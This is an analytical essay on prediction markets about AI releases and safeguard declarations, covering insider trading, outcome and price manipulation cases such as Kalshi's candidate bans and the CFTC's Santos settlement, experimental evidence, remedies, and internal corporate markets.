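The best precedents come from politics, where one person often controls the event a contract covers. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two candidates whom Kalshi disciplined for trading on their own candidacies. Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and a candidate in Virginia's Democratic primary for the US Senate $6,229.30, and suspended both for five years.

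A candidate could buy NO shares on himself and then drop out of the race. Kalshi did not have to show that either man had planned this, because its rules ban trading by anyone with influence over the outcome. An employee of an AI developer who bet on a launch she was working on would also break such a rule, even if the bet did not change how she did her job.

On July 31, 2026, the CFTC settled charges that George Santos, a former congressman, had manipulated a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), the agency said he "controlled" the contract's underlying event.

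According to Akin's account of the CFTC's findings, Santos began buying YES shares on February 12. Early on February 22, he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a serious suit or a bedazzled one to the address. The YES price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his shares at a profit. The next day he posted that his trip had become a nightmare and suggested the weather might cancel the event, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying NO shares. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport television, and he sold his NO shares at a profit too.

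Santos agreed to give up $17,569.98 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty, according to Newsday. He also accepted a three-year trading ban. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*, and his lawyer said Santos had not meant to deceive anyone.

Akin calls the case against Santos the CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market. The agency didn't charge insider trading, probably because Santos was using his own information, as a developer would be if it bet on its own plans.

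The Santos case is only a partial precedent for outcome manipulation. The CFTC found that he made misleading statements that moved the price, but it did not find that he missed the address to win a bet. He didn't need the contract to settle, because he had already sold both positions at a profit. An AI executive who hinted at an imminent launch while holding YES shares, sold them and then announced a delay would be doing something very similar. If she said nothing and quietly moved the launch to win her bet, the Santos settlement would help prosecutors less, although she could still face a case for misusing the company's information.

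### When the government decides

Since June 2026 the US government has also been able to settle some questions about AI releases. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026).

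CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) shows a Polymarket contract on that question at 49 cents on June 16, with 93 traders and $12,650 of trading. Officials who could lift the order directly controlled the result. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) shows another contract, on whether Anthropic would meet that deadline, at 41 cents on June 24. Access returned on July 1. Slightly faster negotiations would have restored it in time. Either side could have slowed the negotiations slightly, though both had much more important reasons than a bet for choosing their pace.

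On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first provide its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the government, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Under Polymarket's rules for GPT-5.6 contracts, a closed beta or private access does not count as a release. An OpenAI employee who knew that the model was finished could therefore have bought YES shares and lost money. Officials who knew about the restrictions before June 26 had better information about the release date than most of the people who built the model.

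Government control makes it harder for a developer's executives to guarantee that a launch will happen on time, but they can still guarantee a delay, so the danger from people holding NO shares remains.

Outsiders also have trouble predicting how officials will act. The administration reportedly finalized a framework for frontier models in early August without publishing it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Anyone in government or at a developer who has read the document has an advantage in these markets, and officials can also decide how to apply it.

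### Remedies

Barring decision-makers from trading is the most direct remedy, because someone with no shares gains nothing by changing the outcome. But the ban works only on people the platform can identify, and an executive can trade through a friend or a new wallet. Chakraborty and Das's results also suggest that a ban might achieve little if some people ignore it, since their market became informative only when Bob was very likely not to trade. A ban on everyone with influence also excludes many of the people who know most about a launch.

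**Position limits** reduce *N*. If nobody could hold more than 2,000 shares, the rise of 10 points would be worth $200 instead of $2,000. Someone with ten accounts could get around the limit, so it too depends on identity checks. A limit would also cap what an outsider could earn from months of honest research. It would change almost nothing in the smallest markets, where few people can buy 2,000 shares anyway.

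A different payout could reduce the incentive without restricting who trades. If a contract paid one cent for each day before a release, up to 100 days, moving the launch by a day would change the value of 20,000 shares by $200. Under an ordinary contract with a deadline that night, the same move could change their value by $20,000. A long delay would still be profitable, but it would be harder to arrange and explain. This approach is less useful for a safeguard declaration, which may never come.

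Independent resolvers prevent a developer from ruling on its own case, but someone has to make sure they are independent. Barron's (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen Polymarket markets that UMA's voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market they were judging, and every one of those voters sided with their bet. This is an obvious conflict of interest, which a platform could remove by barring voters who hold shares. It doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is YES would both bet and vote that way. Even an impartial resolver can only rule on what a developer did, and can't stop the developer from changing a date or a name.

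**Wording tied to outside measurements** takes away some of that power. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* page describes a contract on the score a new Mythos model will get when it first appears in Chatbot Arena's coding rankings. Anthropic can't choose the score, but it can decide not to release a model, and the contract resolves to NO if none is released by the end of 2026. Contracts on dangerous capabilities are also open to influence because the best tests often require access that only the developer can grant. If a contract depended on METR's judgment that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could affect the outcome by delaying METR's access or limiting the data it shared.

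Question writers could also promise refunds if a developer renamed a model or rewrote its framework before the deadline. This would protect traders from accidental changes. But anyone who controlled the framework could then escape a losing bet by rewriting it.

Exchanges can also decline to list such contracts. According to Akin, the CFTC has warned in guidance that contracts depending on one person or a small group may be especially open to manipulation, yet many remain available. Refusing to list them would remove the cash incentive on that exchange, but it would leave questions about safeguard declarations to offshore platforms and to sites like Manifold, where an employee can still change the answer but can win only play money.

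## Pushing a price to influence its readers

Price manipulation means trading, or making misleading statements, to move a price away from what the evidence supports. A manipulator does not need to affect the event itself, and may accept a loss if the people they want to influence see the price.

A developer preparing to sell shares might want a dangerous capability to look far off, so that investors don't worry about delays and officials don't rush to regulate. A group campaigning for regulation, or an investor who has bet against the developer's shares, might want the same capability to look close. These are only possible motives. The accusations against AI companies' staff described earlier concern trading for profit, not attempts to mislead a market's readers.

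There are precedents in politics. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members encouraging them to buy its contracts to influence voters, which moved the price for a while (Chen, Gao and colleagues, *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*). Rothschild and Sethi (2015), who studied the 2012 US presidential election market on the betting exchange Intrade, point out that manipulating such a small market costs little compared with a national campaign's spending.

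### What a misleading push costs

Suppose a contract on a safeguard declaration trades at $0.20, and 20% is a fair estimate of its probability. A lobbyist wants officials to see a price of $0.05. With the automated market maker from the earlier examples (b = 1,000), he has to buy about 1,558 NO shares for $1,386. He makes $172 if no declaration is made and loses the $1,386 if one is, so his expected loss is only about $140.

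Anyone who still believes the probability is 20% can respond to his push by buying YES shares until the price is back at $0.20. This costs $172 and brings a profit of $1,386 if the declaration comes. The expected profit is about $140, the same amount the lobbyist expects to lose. Some economists therefore argue that manipulators can help a market, because their losses pay other people to do research. Robin Hanson and two co-authors tested this in a laboratory by paying half the traders a bonus for higher prices. These traders tried to raise prices, but the others accepted trades at lower prices, and accuracy didn't suffer.

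This correction won't happen if nobody is watching. In a market with 23 traders, the false price might stand for weeks. The correction will also be incomplete if the people watching have little money. A trader with $50 to spend could only raise the price from $0.05 to just under $0.10.

Traders may also hold back because they think the push came from an insider. A trader who sees the price fall to $0.05 knows that an employee may have learned that no declaration is coming. If she thinks an employee and a lobbyist are equally likely to have caused the fall, her estimate drops from 20% to 10%, and she stops buying at $0.10. If she puts the chance of an employee at 75%, her estimate is 5%, and she doesn't trade at all. Prices are therefore easier to manipulate in a market with a reputation for insider trading, because traders are more likely to mistake a false push for an informed one.

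The lobbyist can also push the price again after each correction. Ten rounds would tie up nearly $14,000 until the market resolved, but his expected loss would be only about $1,400.

The cost of moving a price is harder to estimate in a real order book. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades to estimate how much one-sided buying or selling usually accompanies a five-point move. The median was $8,144 in technology markets and $110,183 in sports. They could detect an effect of trading on price in only 43% of the contracts examined, so these figures leave out many markets. The figures also overstate what a manipulator would lose, because a trader who moves a price can later sell the shares acquired.

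A manipulator who wants a large audience also needs journalists to quote the price. Polymarket has an arrangement with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, and its rivals have similar ones with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Still, Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles quoted a market within a week of only about 1.4% of large, one-sided price moves. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move took about $5,000 of trading, but journalists quoted the market after only 0.55% of the large moves. In the most prominent fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the trading required by the share of moves quoted gives between $700,000 and $1 million of trading per quoted move at every level of prominence.

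That would make a press campaign too expensive for most individuals, though not for a large company or a government. But someone who wants to influence one official doesn't need the press if that official looks at the market directly. A few thousand dollars might then be enough, and the contract could be an obscure one.

### Random pushes on Manifold

The best evidence on how long a push lasts comes from a field experiment in Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). The experiment covered 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, between December 2023 and April 2024. In each market, they chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or do nothing. Their bets therefore carried no information, and any lasting difference between the groups had to come from the pushes.

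The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average prices of the two groups. Other traders closed some of it, but slowly:

| Time since the push | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The 60-day figure is less precise than the others, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way, but it is clearly above zero. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a push would have cost more than 200 mana, worth $2 at the time, so the results may not hold for markets with much more money in them.

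A theoretical model in the same paper helps explain why the correction stops partway. Its traders disagree about the true probability and dislike risk, so each bets only a little more when the price moves away from their estimate. In a simulation, 11 such traders undid only about 40% of a push. Adding traders made the correction faster and more complete. More of the push survived when traders treated the market price as evidence about the true probability, and all of it survived when they relied on the price alone.

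The Manifold results fit this explanation. Within a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in the rest. In markets where somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours, they had undone about half. The figure was 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, perhaps because traders could check the price against a separate estimate. The evidence for the Metaculus difference is weaker, since few of the markets had a counterpart there. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect the results.

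Mana could only go to charity, so traders may not have cared enough to correct the prices. To test this, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time with pushes of four points. They spent an average of $15.72 on each. Other traders again undid part of the change, possibly faster than before, but real money at these stakes didn't eliminate the effect. On each of the six days with complete data, average prices were still higher after upward pushes than after downward ones.

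They think their results understate the danger, because a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the size of the bets. But a five-point move is small and leaves the price looking plausible. A jump from 20% to 80% with no news would probably attract more attention and more correction.

### How large a manipulator has to be

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) seems much more reassuring. It simulates an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with a very large budget and a fixed, mistaken belief. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price noticeably. The well-informed traders made money by betting against it.

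In a simplified version of the model, they derived a formula for the error that remains once the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

If the fair price is $0.20 and a whale insists on $0.05, the whale holds the price at about $0.14 with 40% of the money and at about $0.185 with 10%. Smaller whales therefore still have some effect, although the distortion stood out in the simulations at 40%.

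The price took longer to recover when the other traders were slow to change their minds. Moderate herding, in which traders partly adopted the market price as their own estimate, made little difference. When traders relied entirely on the market price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most, but not how often real whales succeed. Smart and colleagues expect the 40% threshold to change with the simulation's settings. The whale in their model just has a mistaken belief, and they didn't model anyone who profits outside the market from a false price.

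The simulation assumes that traders keep receiving fresh, independent readings of the truth, which are imprecise but right on average, so they have good reason to bet against the whale. This assumption matters especially for AI developers, because traders in a market on a safeguard declaration may get no such readings for months while the test results are inside the company. The amounts of money are also very different. In a contract with only a few hundred dollars at stake, one person could easily supply 40%.

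### When everyone knows the motive

Chen and colleagues asked whether a market can still work when one trader openly benefits from a high price. In their main example, a health agency uses a market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. A vaccine maker has private information about the coming flu season, but it will also sell more vaccines if the price suggests a bad one.

In the model, Alice, the vaccine maker, trades first, and Bob, who has his own information, trades second. The agency acts on the price after Bob's trade. Both traders know exactly how much Alice gains from a higher final price.

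A numerical example from the paper, scaled up to the market maker used here, shows the problem. Alice's honest estimate is 64% if her information points to a bad season and 54% if it points to a milder one. Convincing Bob that a bad season is likely would raise the final price by 10 points and earn her $100 in vaccine sales. If she expects a milder season but pushes the price to $0.64, her expected loss in the market is only $21. She would therefore lie, so Bob can't trust a price of $0.64.

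Alice can solve this by overshooting. If she pushes the price to $0.75 when her information points to a milder season, her expected loss is about $103, more than the lie would earn her. When her information points to a bad season, the expected loss is only about $30. Bob can therefore infer from the high price that she expects a bad season. He combines this with his own information and corrects the price, so the agency sees an accurate price even though Alice's was exaggerated.

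This works only if Alice would be willing to pay at least as much for credibility when she expects a bad season as when she doesn't. This condition always holds if her information and Bob's are independent. When it fails, no equilibrium reveals everything she knows. Even when it holds, there can be other equilibria in which she sometimes or always makes the same trade whatever she knows, so Bob learns less or nothing from it.

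The more serious difficulty is that Bob has to know about Alice's motive. Chen and colleagues proved that if Bob is unsure whether Alice has an outside incentive, and that incentive would be large enough, the market can't reveal everything she knows. A manipulator who expects a mild season can then push the price to $0.64, and Bob can't distinguish her from an honest trader who expects a bad one.

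Traders on Polymarket are in this weaker position because they rarely know who owns a wallet. A developer with a stake in looking safe, a campaigner and an independent researcher could all place the same bet. Kalshi checks its users' identities, but that doesn't help other traders unless they learn the results.

### When readers distrust an accurate price

The possibility of a false push can make a market less useful, even if traders correct every one. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied this with students at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders and four "managers". The traders bet on which of three possible states was true. The researchers gave one clue to half of the traders and a different clue to the other half, and the two clues together revealed the answer.

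The managers saw the prices and voted on what to do. Each manager earned 400 points if the group chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if it chose a wrong policy, and earned 100 if it kept the status quo. In some rounds, two traders were manipulators who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether a round had manipulators. In the others, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators.

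Suspicion of manipulation made managers less likely to follow the price even in rounds without manipulators. In those rounds, the highest price pointed to the true state 93% of the time when everyone knew that the market was clean, and 95% of the time when they didn't. But managers followed the highest price in 89.3% of votes in the first case and only 75.6% in the second, when more of them chose the status quo. Their votes in the second case were worth an average of 237 points, 63% of the 374 they would have earned by always following the price.

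Prices became less reliable when manipulators were present. The highest price was right in 75% of rounds with a public warning and 68% without one. Following it would still have earned managers more on average than ignoring the market, but they followed it in fewer than 60% of votes and often chose a policy despite price evidence against it. They earned fewer than the 100 points they could have earned by always voting for the status quo.

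Unlike these students, officials reading an AI market usually have other evidence, such as published test results, so they may lose less by distrusting a price. The experiment's 50% chance of manipulators is also far higher than most officials would have reason to suspect. The experiment shows that suspicion can lead people to disregard good information, but the size of the loss could be very different outside the laboratory.

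### Markets suspected of insider trading

The experiment tested suspicion of manipulation, and suspicion of insider trading might have the opposite effect. An official who believes that Anthropic employees are betting on a safeguard declaration could reasonably take the price more seriously. If the price jumps from $0.20 to $0.60 overnight, an employee may have seen alarming test results. But a campaigner could have bought the same shares to create that impression. The official can't tell from the price which happened, so they may dismiss a real warning or act on a false one.

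Choo and colleagues suggest that restricting who may trade could increase trust as well as reduce manipulation, if the people using the prices know about the restrictions. This favors platforms that check identities and publish their enforcement, since a ban would do little for trust if nobody believed in it.

Readers can also protect themselves to some extent. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists who quote a price also give the platform, the contract's wording, the time and the recent trading volume. A separate forecast of the same event also helps, especially if the forecasters explain their reasoning and don't simply copy the market. Averaging the price over a week would help much less, since about three quarters of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes remained after seven days.

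## What insider trading does to warnings of dangerous capability

Suppose nobody is manipulating a market on a safeguard declaration, and the price jumps because an employee trades on what she knows her company will announce. The price is now more accurate, but it may still be a poor warning. The jump might come only a day before the announcement, or the company might be taking a precaution over a model that turns out to be less dangerous than it feared.

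### The case for insiders

Robin Hanson wants insiders to trade because, he reasons, markets exist to inform decisions and insiders make prices more accurate, according to *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026). Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, likes the "financial incentive" his site gives people to reveal what they know, InGame reports. Tom Rietz, a finance professor on the board of the Iowa Electronic Market, an academic prediction market, also thinks that anyone who wants the most informative price should want insiders to trade, according to Tippie College of Business (2026).

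The argument seems stronger for AI than for most subjects, because much of the evidence starts out inside a few companies. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the longest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. Outsiders could have used those months to prepare for a model much more capable than they expected. But the article also reports that, while some company employees have moderately changed their views on the risks because of what they saw at work, others say the private information made little difference.

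*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a forum post, suggests subsidizing important markets and favors more openness about the capabilities and risks at AI companies. The subsidies could be cheap. With the automated market maker from the earlier examples (b = 1,000), subsidizing 100 markets with two answers each would cost a funder at most about $69,000.

Insider trading would be most useful as a warning if a developer had found a danger and wanted to keep it quiet. An employee who was afraid to speak to a journalist could still buy YES shares, and the company would struggle to stop the price from rising. But this would work only if someone had already opened a suitable market and the company eventually did something that settled it.

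### Outsiders leave and secrets leak

Dubach worries that prediction markets could decline if nobody restrains insiders, because casual traders and market makers would leave. He takes preliminary Federal Reserve research, which found useful forecasts in Kalshi's prices, as a reason to protect participation. Losing outsiders would be especially bad for early warnings, because they can study published test results and company filings at any time, while insiders have no special advantage until there is inside information to know.

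This hasn't clearly happened so far. Market makers have mostly stayed on Kalshi because casual traders overpay, as described earlier. But Gomez-Cram and his co-authors found little sign that suspected insiders were responsible for Polymarket's accuracy, so it isn't clear that losing them would make the market much less accurate.

Rietz also sees a downside to insider trading, since insiders can take money from people who use a market to protect themselves against a risk. A software company whose product depended on a new model might buy NO shares in a market on whether the model will be released by a certain date, as insurance against a delay. Frequent insider trading would make that insurance more expensive.

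Trading can also reveal secrets that deserve protection. Senator Elissa Slotkin called a soldier's bet on a coming military mission an "operational risk", and Roytburg reports that Hanson didn't dispute this. Hanson accepts that organizations may use contracts to try to keep their secrets, but he objects to requiring everyone to help them.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Traders who knew about it bet on Manifold that it was coming, and the center wanted the market deleted, according to *A Manifold Market Leaked the AI Extinction Statement*. The leak probably did little harm, because the center was going to publish the statement anyway. But the traders were betting play money, which suggests that people will leak a secret through a market even when they can't make money from it.

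A leak about a dangerous model could do more damage, although a price reveals very little detail. If a contract on a cybersecurity threshold jumped to $0.95, hackers would learn that the developer was about to declare something, but not how to break into anything. The greater harm might be to safety work inside the company. The forum post that favors subsidies concedes that people sometimes behave worse if they expect their information to leak. A developer worried about bets might let 20 people read its full risk reports instead of 200, leaving fewer people to spot a mistake or object to a decision.

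### Accuracy and lead time

The Brier score of a single forecast is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an earlier price of $0.20 scores (1 − 0.20)², or 0.64, while a price of $0.95 scores 0.0025.

Lead time is the time between a forecast's warning and the event it warns of. Insider trading can make a market's closing price much more accurate while adding little lead time. Suppose a contract on a safeguard declaration opens 90 days before the company makes one. The price stays at $0.20 for 88 days, and then insiders raise it to $0.95 for the last two. The closing score improves from 0.64 to 0.0025, but the average over the 90 days improves only from 0.64 to about 0.626. The table compares this with a market in which outsiders do good research and raise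 the price to $0.50 with 60 days left.

| Price before the declaration | Closing Brier score | 90-day average | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 throughout | 0.64 | 0.64 | None |
| $0.20 for 88 days, then $0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.626 | 2 days |
| $0.20 for 30 days, then $0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 60 days |

The market with insiders looks much better when judged by closing prices, but a hospital that needed to replace vulnerable software before the release of a model good at hacking would much rather have had the 60 days, even though $0.50 is a less certain warning. The outsiders' research would also have looked worse if no declaration had come, because a price of $0.50 would then have scored 0.25 and a price of $0.20 only 0.04. One event isn't enough to tell which price was reasonable, since events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five.

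*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score, which has the same limitation as a closing score. It is the share of a market's total price movement that takes place before the public can observe the event. In the example, the price moves 75 cents before the announcement and 5 cents after it, so the score is about 94%. The score would be the same whether the insiders bought two months or two minutes before the announcement.

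Most of the suspicious bets on AI companies came shortly before the events they predicted. The accounts that The Information identified bet on GPT-5.2 in roughly the week before its release, and the 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser opened in the 40 hours before its unveiling. Roytburg's examples from outside AI are similar. Markets revealed a surprise Super Bowl guest a day early, and a trader made about $300,000 betting on presidential pardons in the final hours of the Biden administration.

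Insiders have little reason to bet much sooner. The employee in the earlier examples makes the same $1,558 whether she buys three months or three days before the announcement, if the price is the same. Buying early ties up her money and leaves more time for the company to change its plans. She would hurry if she thought a colleague might buy first, but she may not have that worry until several people know the plans.

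But outsiders may be overlooking some early bets. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors used a rule that flagged only accounts opened within seven days before an event, so it would have missed an insider who opened an account and bought two months ahead. Insiders may also bet later on launch dates than they would on dangerous capabilities, because a company can change a launch date until the last moment but may have its test results weeks earlier.

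### When silence pays

Forecasters who compete with one another have a reason to keep useful information to themselves, because explaining a good insight helps rivals catch up. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) describe this problem in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, which covers sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where people submit probabilities and compare their scores.

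Eight of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast, and one of the ten said they had cut back after realizing that sharing didn't benefit them, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organizers began requiring each participant to publish at least three comments. The low rates are only suggestive evidence that competition discourages sharing, because writing comments also takes time and many people wouldn't bother even without competition.

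An employee with a bet has an incentive similar to the one Sempere and Lawsen describe, though they weren't writing about AI developers' staff. Suppose a safety engineer finds an alarming test result while the contract trades at $0.20. If she buys first, she can make $1,558. If she tells her colleagues first and their trades push the price to $0.80, she can make only $172. Speaking up promptly would cost her $1,386. She might need weeks to buy enough shares without attracting attention, and during that time the people who could respond to the danger wouldn't know about it.

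Her incentive reverses once she has bought, because she now gains if the company declares safeguards. She might therefore exaggerate the result. A colleague with NO shares would gain by playing it down or delaying the next test until after the contract's deadline. For most engineers at a leading AI company, $1,386 is trivial compared with their salary and reputation, so the temptation is probably weak in today's small markets, but it would grow if the markets did.

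Competition can also encourage people to publish false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a dubious poll by an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, that showed the singer Kid Rock leading a sitting US senator. Shares in her re-election on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 to 63 cents before closing at 70. The firm denied trying to move the market.

Rules that reward people for being right early, meant to increase lead time, are easy to get wrong. Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's Brier score over time and weighted it by the share of the question's open period in which the forecaster took part. If the event happened early, the question closed early, so anyone who had forecast from the start counted as having taken part throughout.

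Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and no chance after that, but the question stays open for a year. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes the 10% figure would get the best expected score by reporting 74% during the first two weeks. If the event happens, the early forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, 50 weeks of easy, correct forecasts outweigh the early error. A question on whether a developer will declare a dangerous capability has the same structure, because a declaration would settle it at once. A badly designed reward for early warnings would therefore produce false alarms. Sempere and Lawsen propose a corrected version of the score.

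### What a declaration implies about the model

Even an early and accurate price on a declaration is only indirect evidence about a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous capability. Its developer has a 90% chance of declaring stronger safeguards if the capability exists and a 40% chance if it doesn't, because the company likes to be careful. The chance of a declaration is then

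0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

If the company makes the declaration, the chance that the capability exists is 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. An insider who revealed with complete certainty that the declaration was coming would therefore raise a reader's estimate of that chance by only 19 points. Learning that no declaration was coming would be more informative in this example, because it would lower the estimate to about 14%.

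The result depends heavily on how cautious the developer is. If it declared safeguards for only 5% of models without the capability, a declaration would raise the estimate to about 95%. Precautionary declarations are probably good for safety, but they make betting on declarations less useful for learning what models can do.

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model hadn't passed the ASL-3 capability threshold. The policy then in force required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, so the announcement contained some information about capability. Anthropic had also ruled out the need for the next level of protection.

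But there were practical reasons for the timing too. Anthropic wrote that launching under the stronger standard let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun the work in anticipation of later models, when its newest model didn't require it. The security measures alone involved more than 100 controls. An engineer working on those controls could have guessed from their progress that a declaration was near, without seeing any biology test results. If she had bought YES shares, traders might have taken the rising price as a sign that the tests had gone badly.

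### Markets among employees

A developer could try to benefit from insiders' knowledge without public betting by running a market for its own staff. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the best evidence, comparing the average squared errors of three companies' markets with those of experts' forecasts.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
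| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, outside news, fun | Car sales, appeal of new features | Economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Rewards | $10,000 in prizes per quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition for the best traders |
| Market's error as a share of the experts' | 73% | 74% | 91–92% |

The markets beat the experts at all three companies, but the comparisons aren't equally demanding. Ford's experts made formal sales forecasts that the company used to plan production. The market's advantage over them was large, but it rested on 78 forecasts and had about a one in ten probability of arising by chance. At Google and Koch, the "experts" had only chosen the ranges or cutoffs for the contracts, perhaps without much effort. The markets' advantage at those two companies was much less likely to be luck.

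At Google, people working on the project in question and their friends made about 10% of trades. They tended to bet on good outcomes and didn't earn better returns than other traders. The optimism was greatest about whether projects would finish on schedule, where shares in success were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points. Experienced engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but were less personally involved, made money by trading in the other direction.

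Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't tell how much of the insiders' optimism was sincere and how much was an attempt to impress managers. Some of it was probably sincere, since Google's staff became more optimistic after the company's stock price rose. The bias largely disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and less skilled ones left.

It is hard to guess how an AI developer's safety staff would be biased. People who built a model might overestimate its abilities out of pride, or underestimate its dangers because they want to release it. Either way, the Google results suggest that the market should include knowledgeable people from other teams.

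*Improving decisions with market information* (Dianat and Siemroth, 2021) tested in the laboratory how well such a market informs a manager. Workers knew the state of a project and could reveal it by trading, and a manager had to choose the action that suited that state. The experiment compared two market designs, and without guidance the one that was better in theory led to worse decisions. When the organizers explained to participants how the market should work, decisions improved and the two designs performed about equally well, though the theoretically better one had less mispricing. An AI developer would probably need to train both its staff and its executives before relying on a market, and the experiment can't show how people would trade with their careers at stake.

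Keeping the group of traders small would protect secrets, and Koch's experience suggests that a small market can work. Koch invited 58 employees, and the 57 who took part made an average of about 220 trades each. A developer could invite a similar number of people who already had access to its test results. An automated market maker, which Koch also used, would let them trade even when few colleagues were active.

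Choosing the questions would be harder. Employees get better at forecasting when they bet often and learn the results, but a model rarely crosses a new danger threshold. They could instead bet on whether a model will pass a particular biology test next month, or whether the security team will finish its work before the launch. These bets would give them practice and could show executives that a schedule was unrealistic.

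A market on actual harm can also make staff lose bets because executives heeded their warning. Suppose staff bet that a model will cause a serious incident by December, executives respond by postponing its release, and no incident happens. The staff lose their bets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe "decision markets", in which the company cancels all trades if it doesn't take the action in question. In such a market, staff could bet on what would happen if the company released the model on schedule, and they would get their stakes back if it didn't.

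Managers also have to be willing to use the answer. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that even very accurate markets normally have negligible impact if they don't change decisions. At Google, employees in the staff market had correctly bet against a goal to hire a certain executive, which the company had missed for six quarters. A senior manager acknowledged this at a company meeting and announced changes to the search, and Google filled the job that quarter.

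Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited markets that had forecast problems with projects. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Executives may dislike having a public record that they were warned, and an AI developer's executives could react the same way to a market forecasting that their next model would be dangerous. The prices would be harder to ignore if they were also sent to the board and outside reviewers.

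Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that corporate trials have all been small. An internal market seems worth trying as one source of safety advice, especially as it costs little and doesn't pay staff to exploit the public. It wouldn't warn anyone outside the company unless the company acted on it or published the results.

### Trading compared with disclosure

Employees, developers and outside reviewers can also warn people by publishing what they know. A price gives readers a single number, while a published test result lets them check the evidence, judge how serious the danger is and decide what to do.

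*An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer, 2009) compared trading on private information with disclosure. In each of 18 markets, six or seven participants bet on which of six hypotheses about a biochemical process was true. Before each of seven rounds, the researchers gave out the result of an imperfect test. In six markets everyone saw it, in another six only one randomly chosen trader did, and in the last six one trader saw it first and everyone else saw it halfway through the round.

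The markets with only private information did worst. In three of the six, the price was further from the truth than the average belief of people who had the same clues but didn't trade. Some prices implied a 10% chance for a hypothesis that should have had 90%. The markets with delayed disclosure were as accurate as those with immediate disclosure, and traders could still profit from seeing a result first.

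In the private markets, traders had to combine several imperfect clues. An employee who already knows that her company will declare safeguards doesn't need to combine clues, so her trades could reveal the decision. The experiment is more relevant to assessing the underlying danger, because one team might have a worrying biology result and another might know that a safeguard doesn't work. Publishing both results would probably inform people better than waiting for the two teams to trade.

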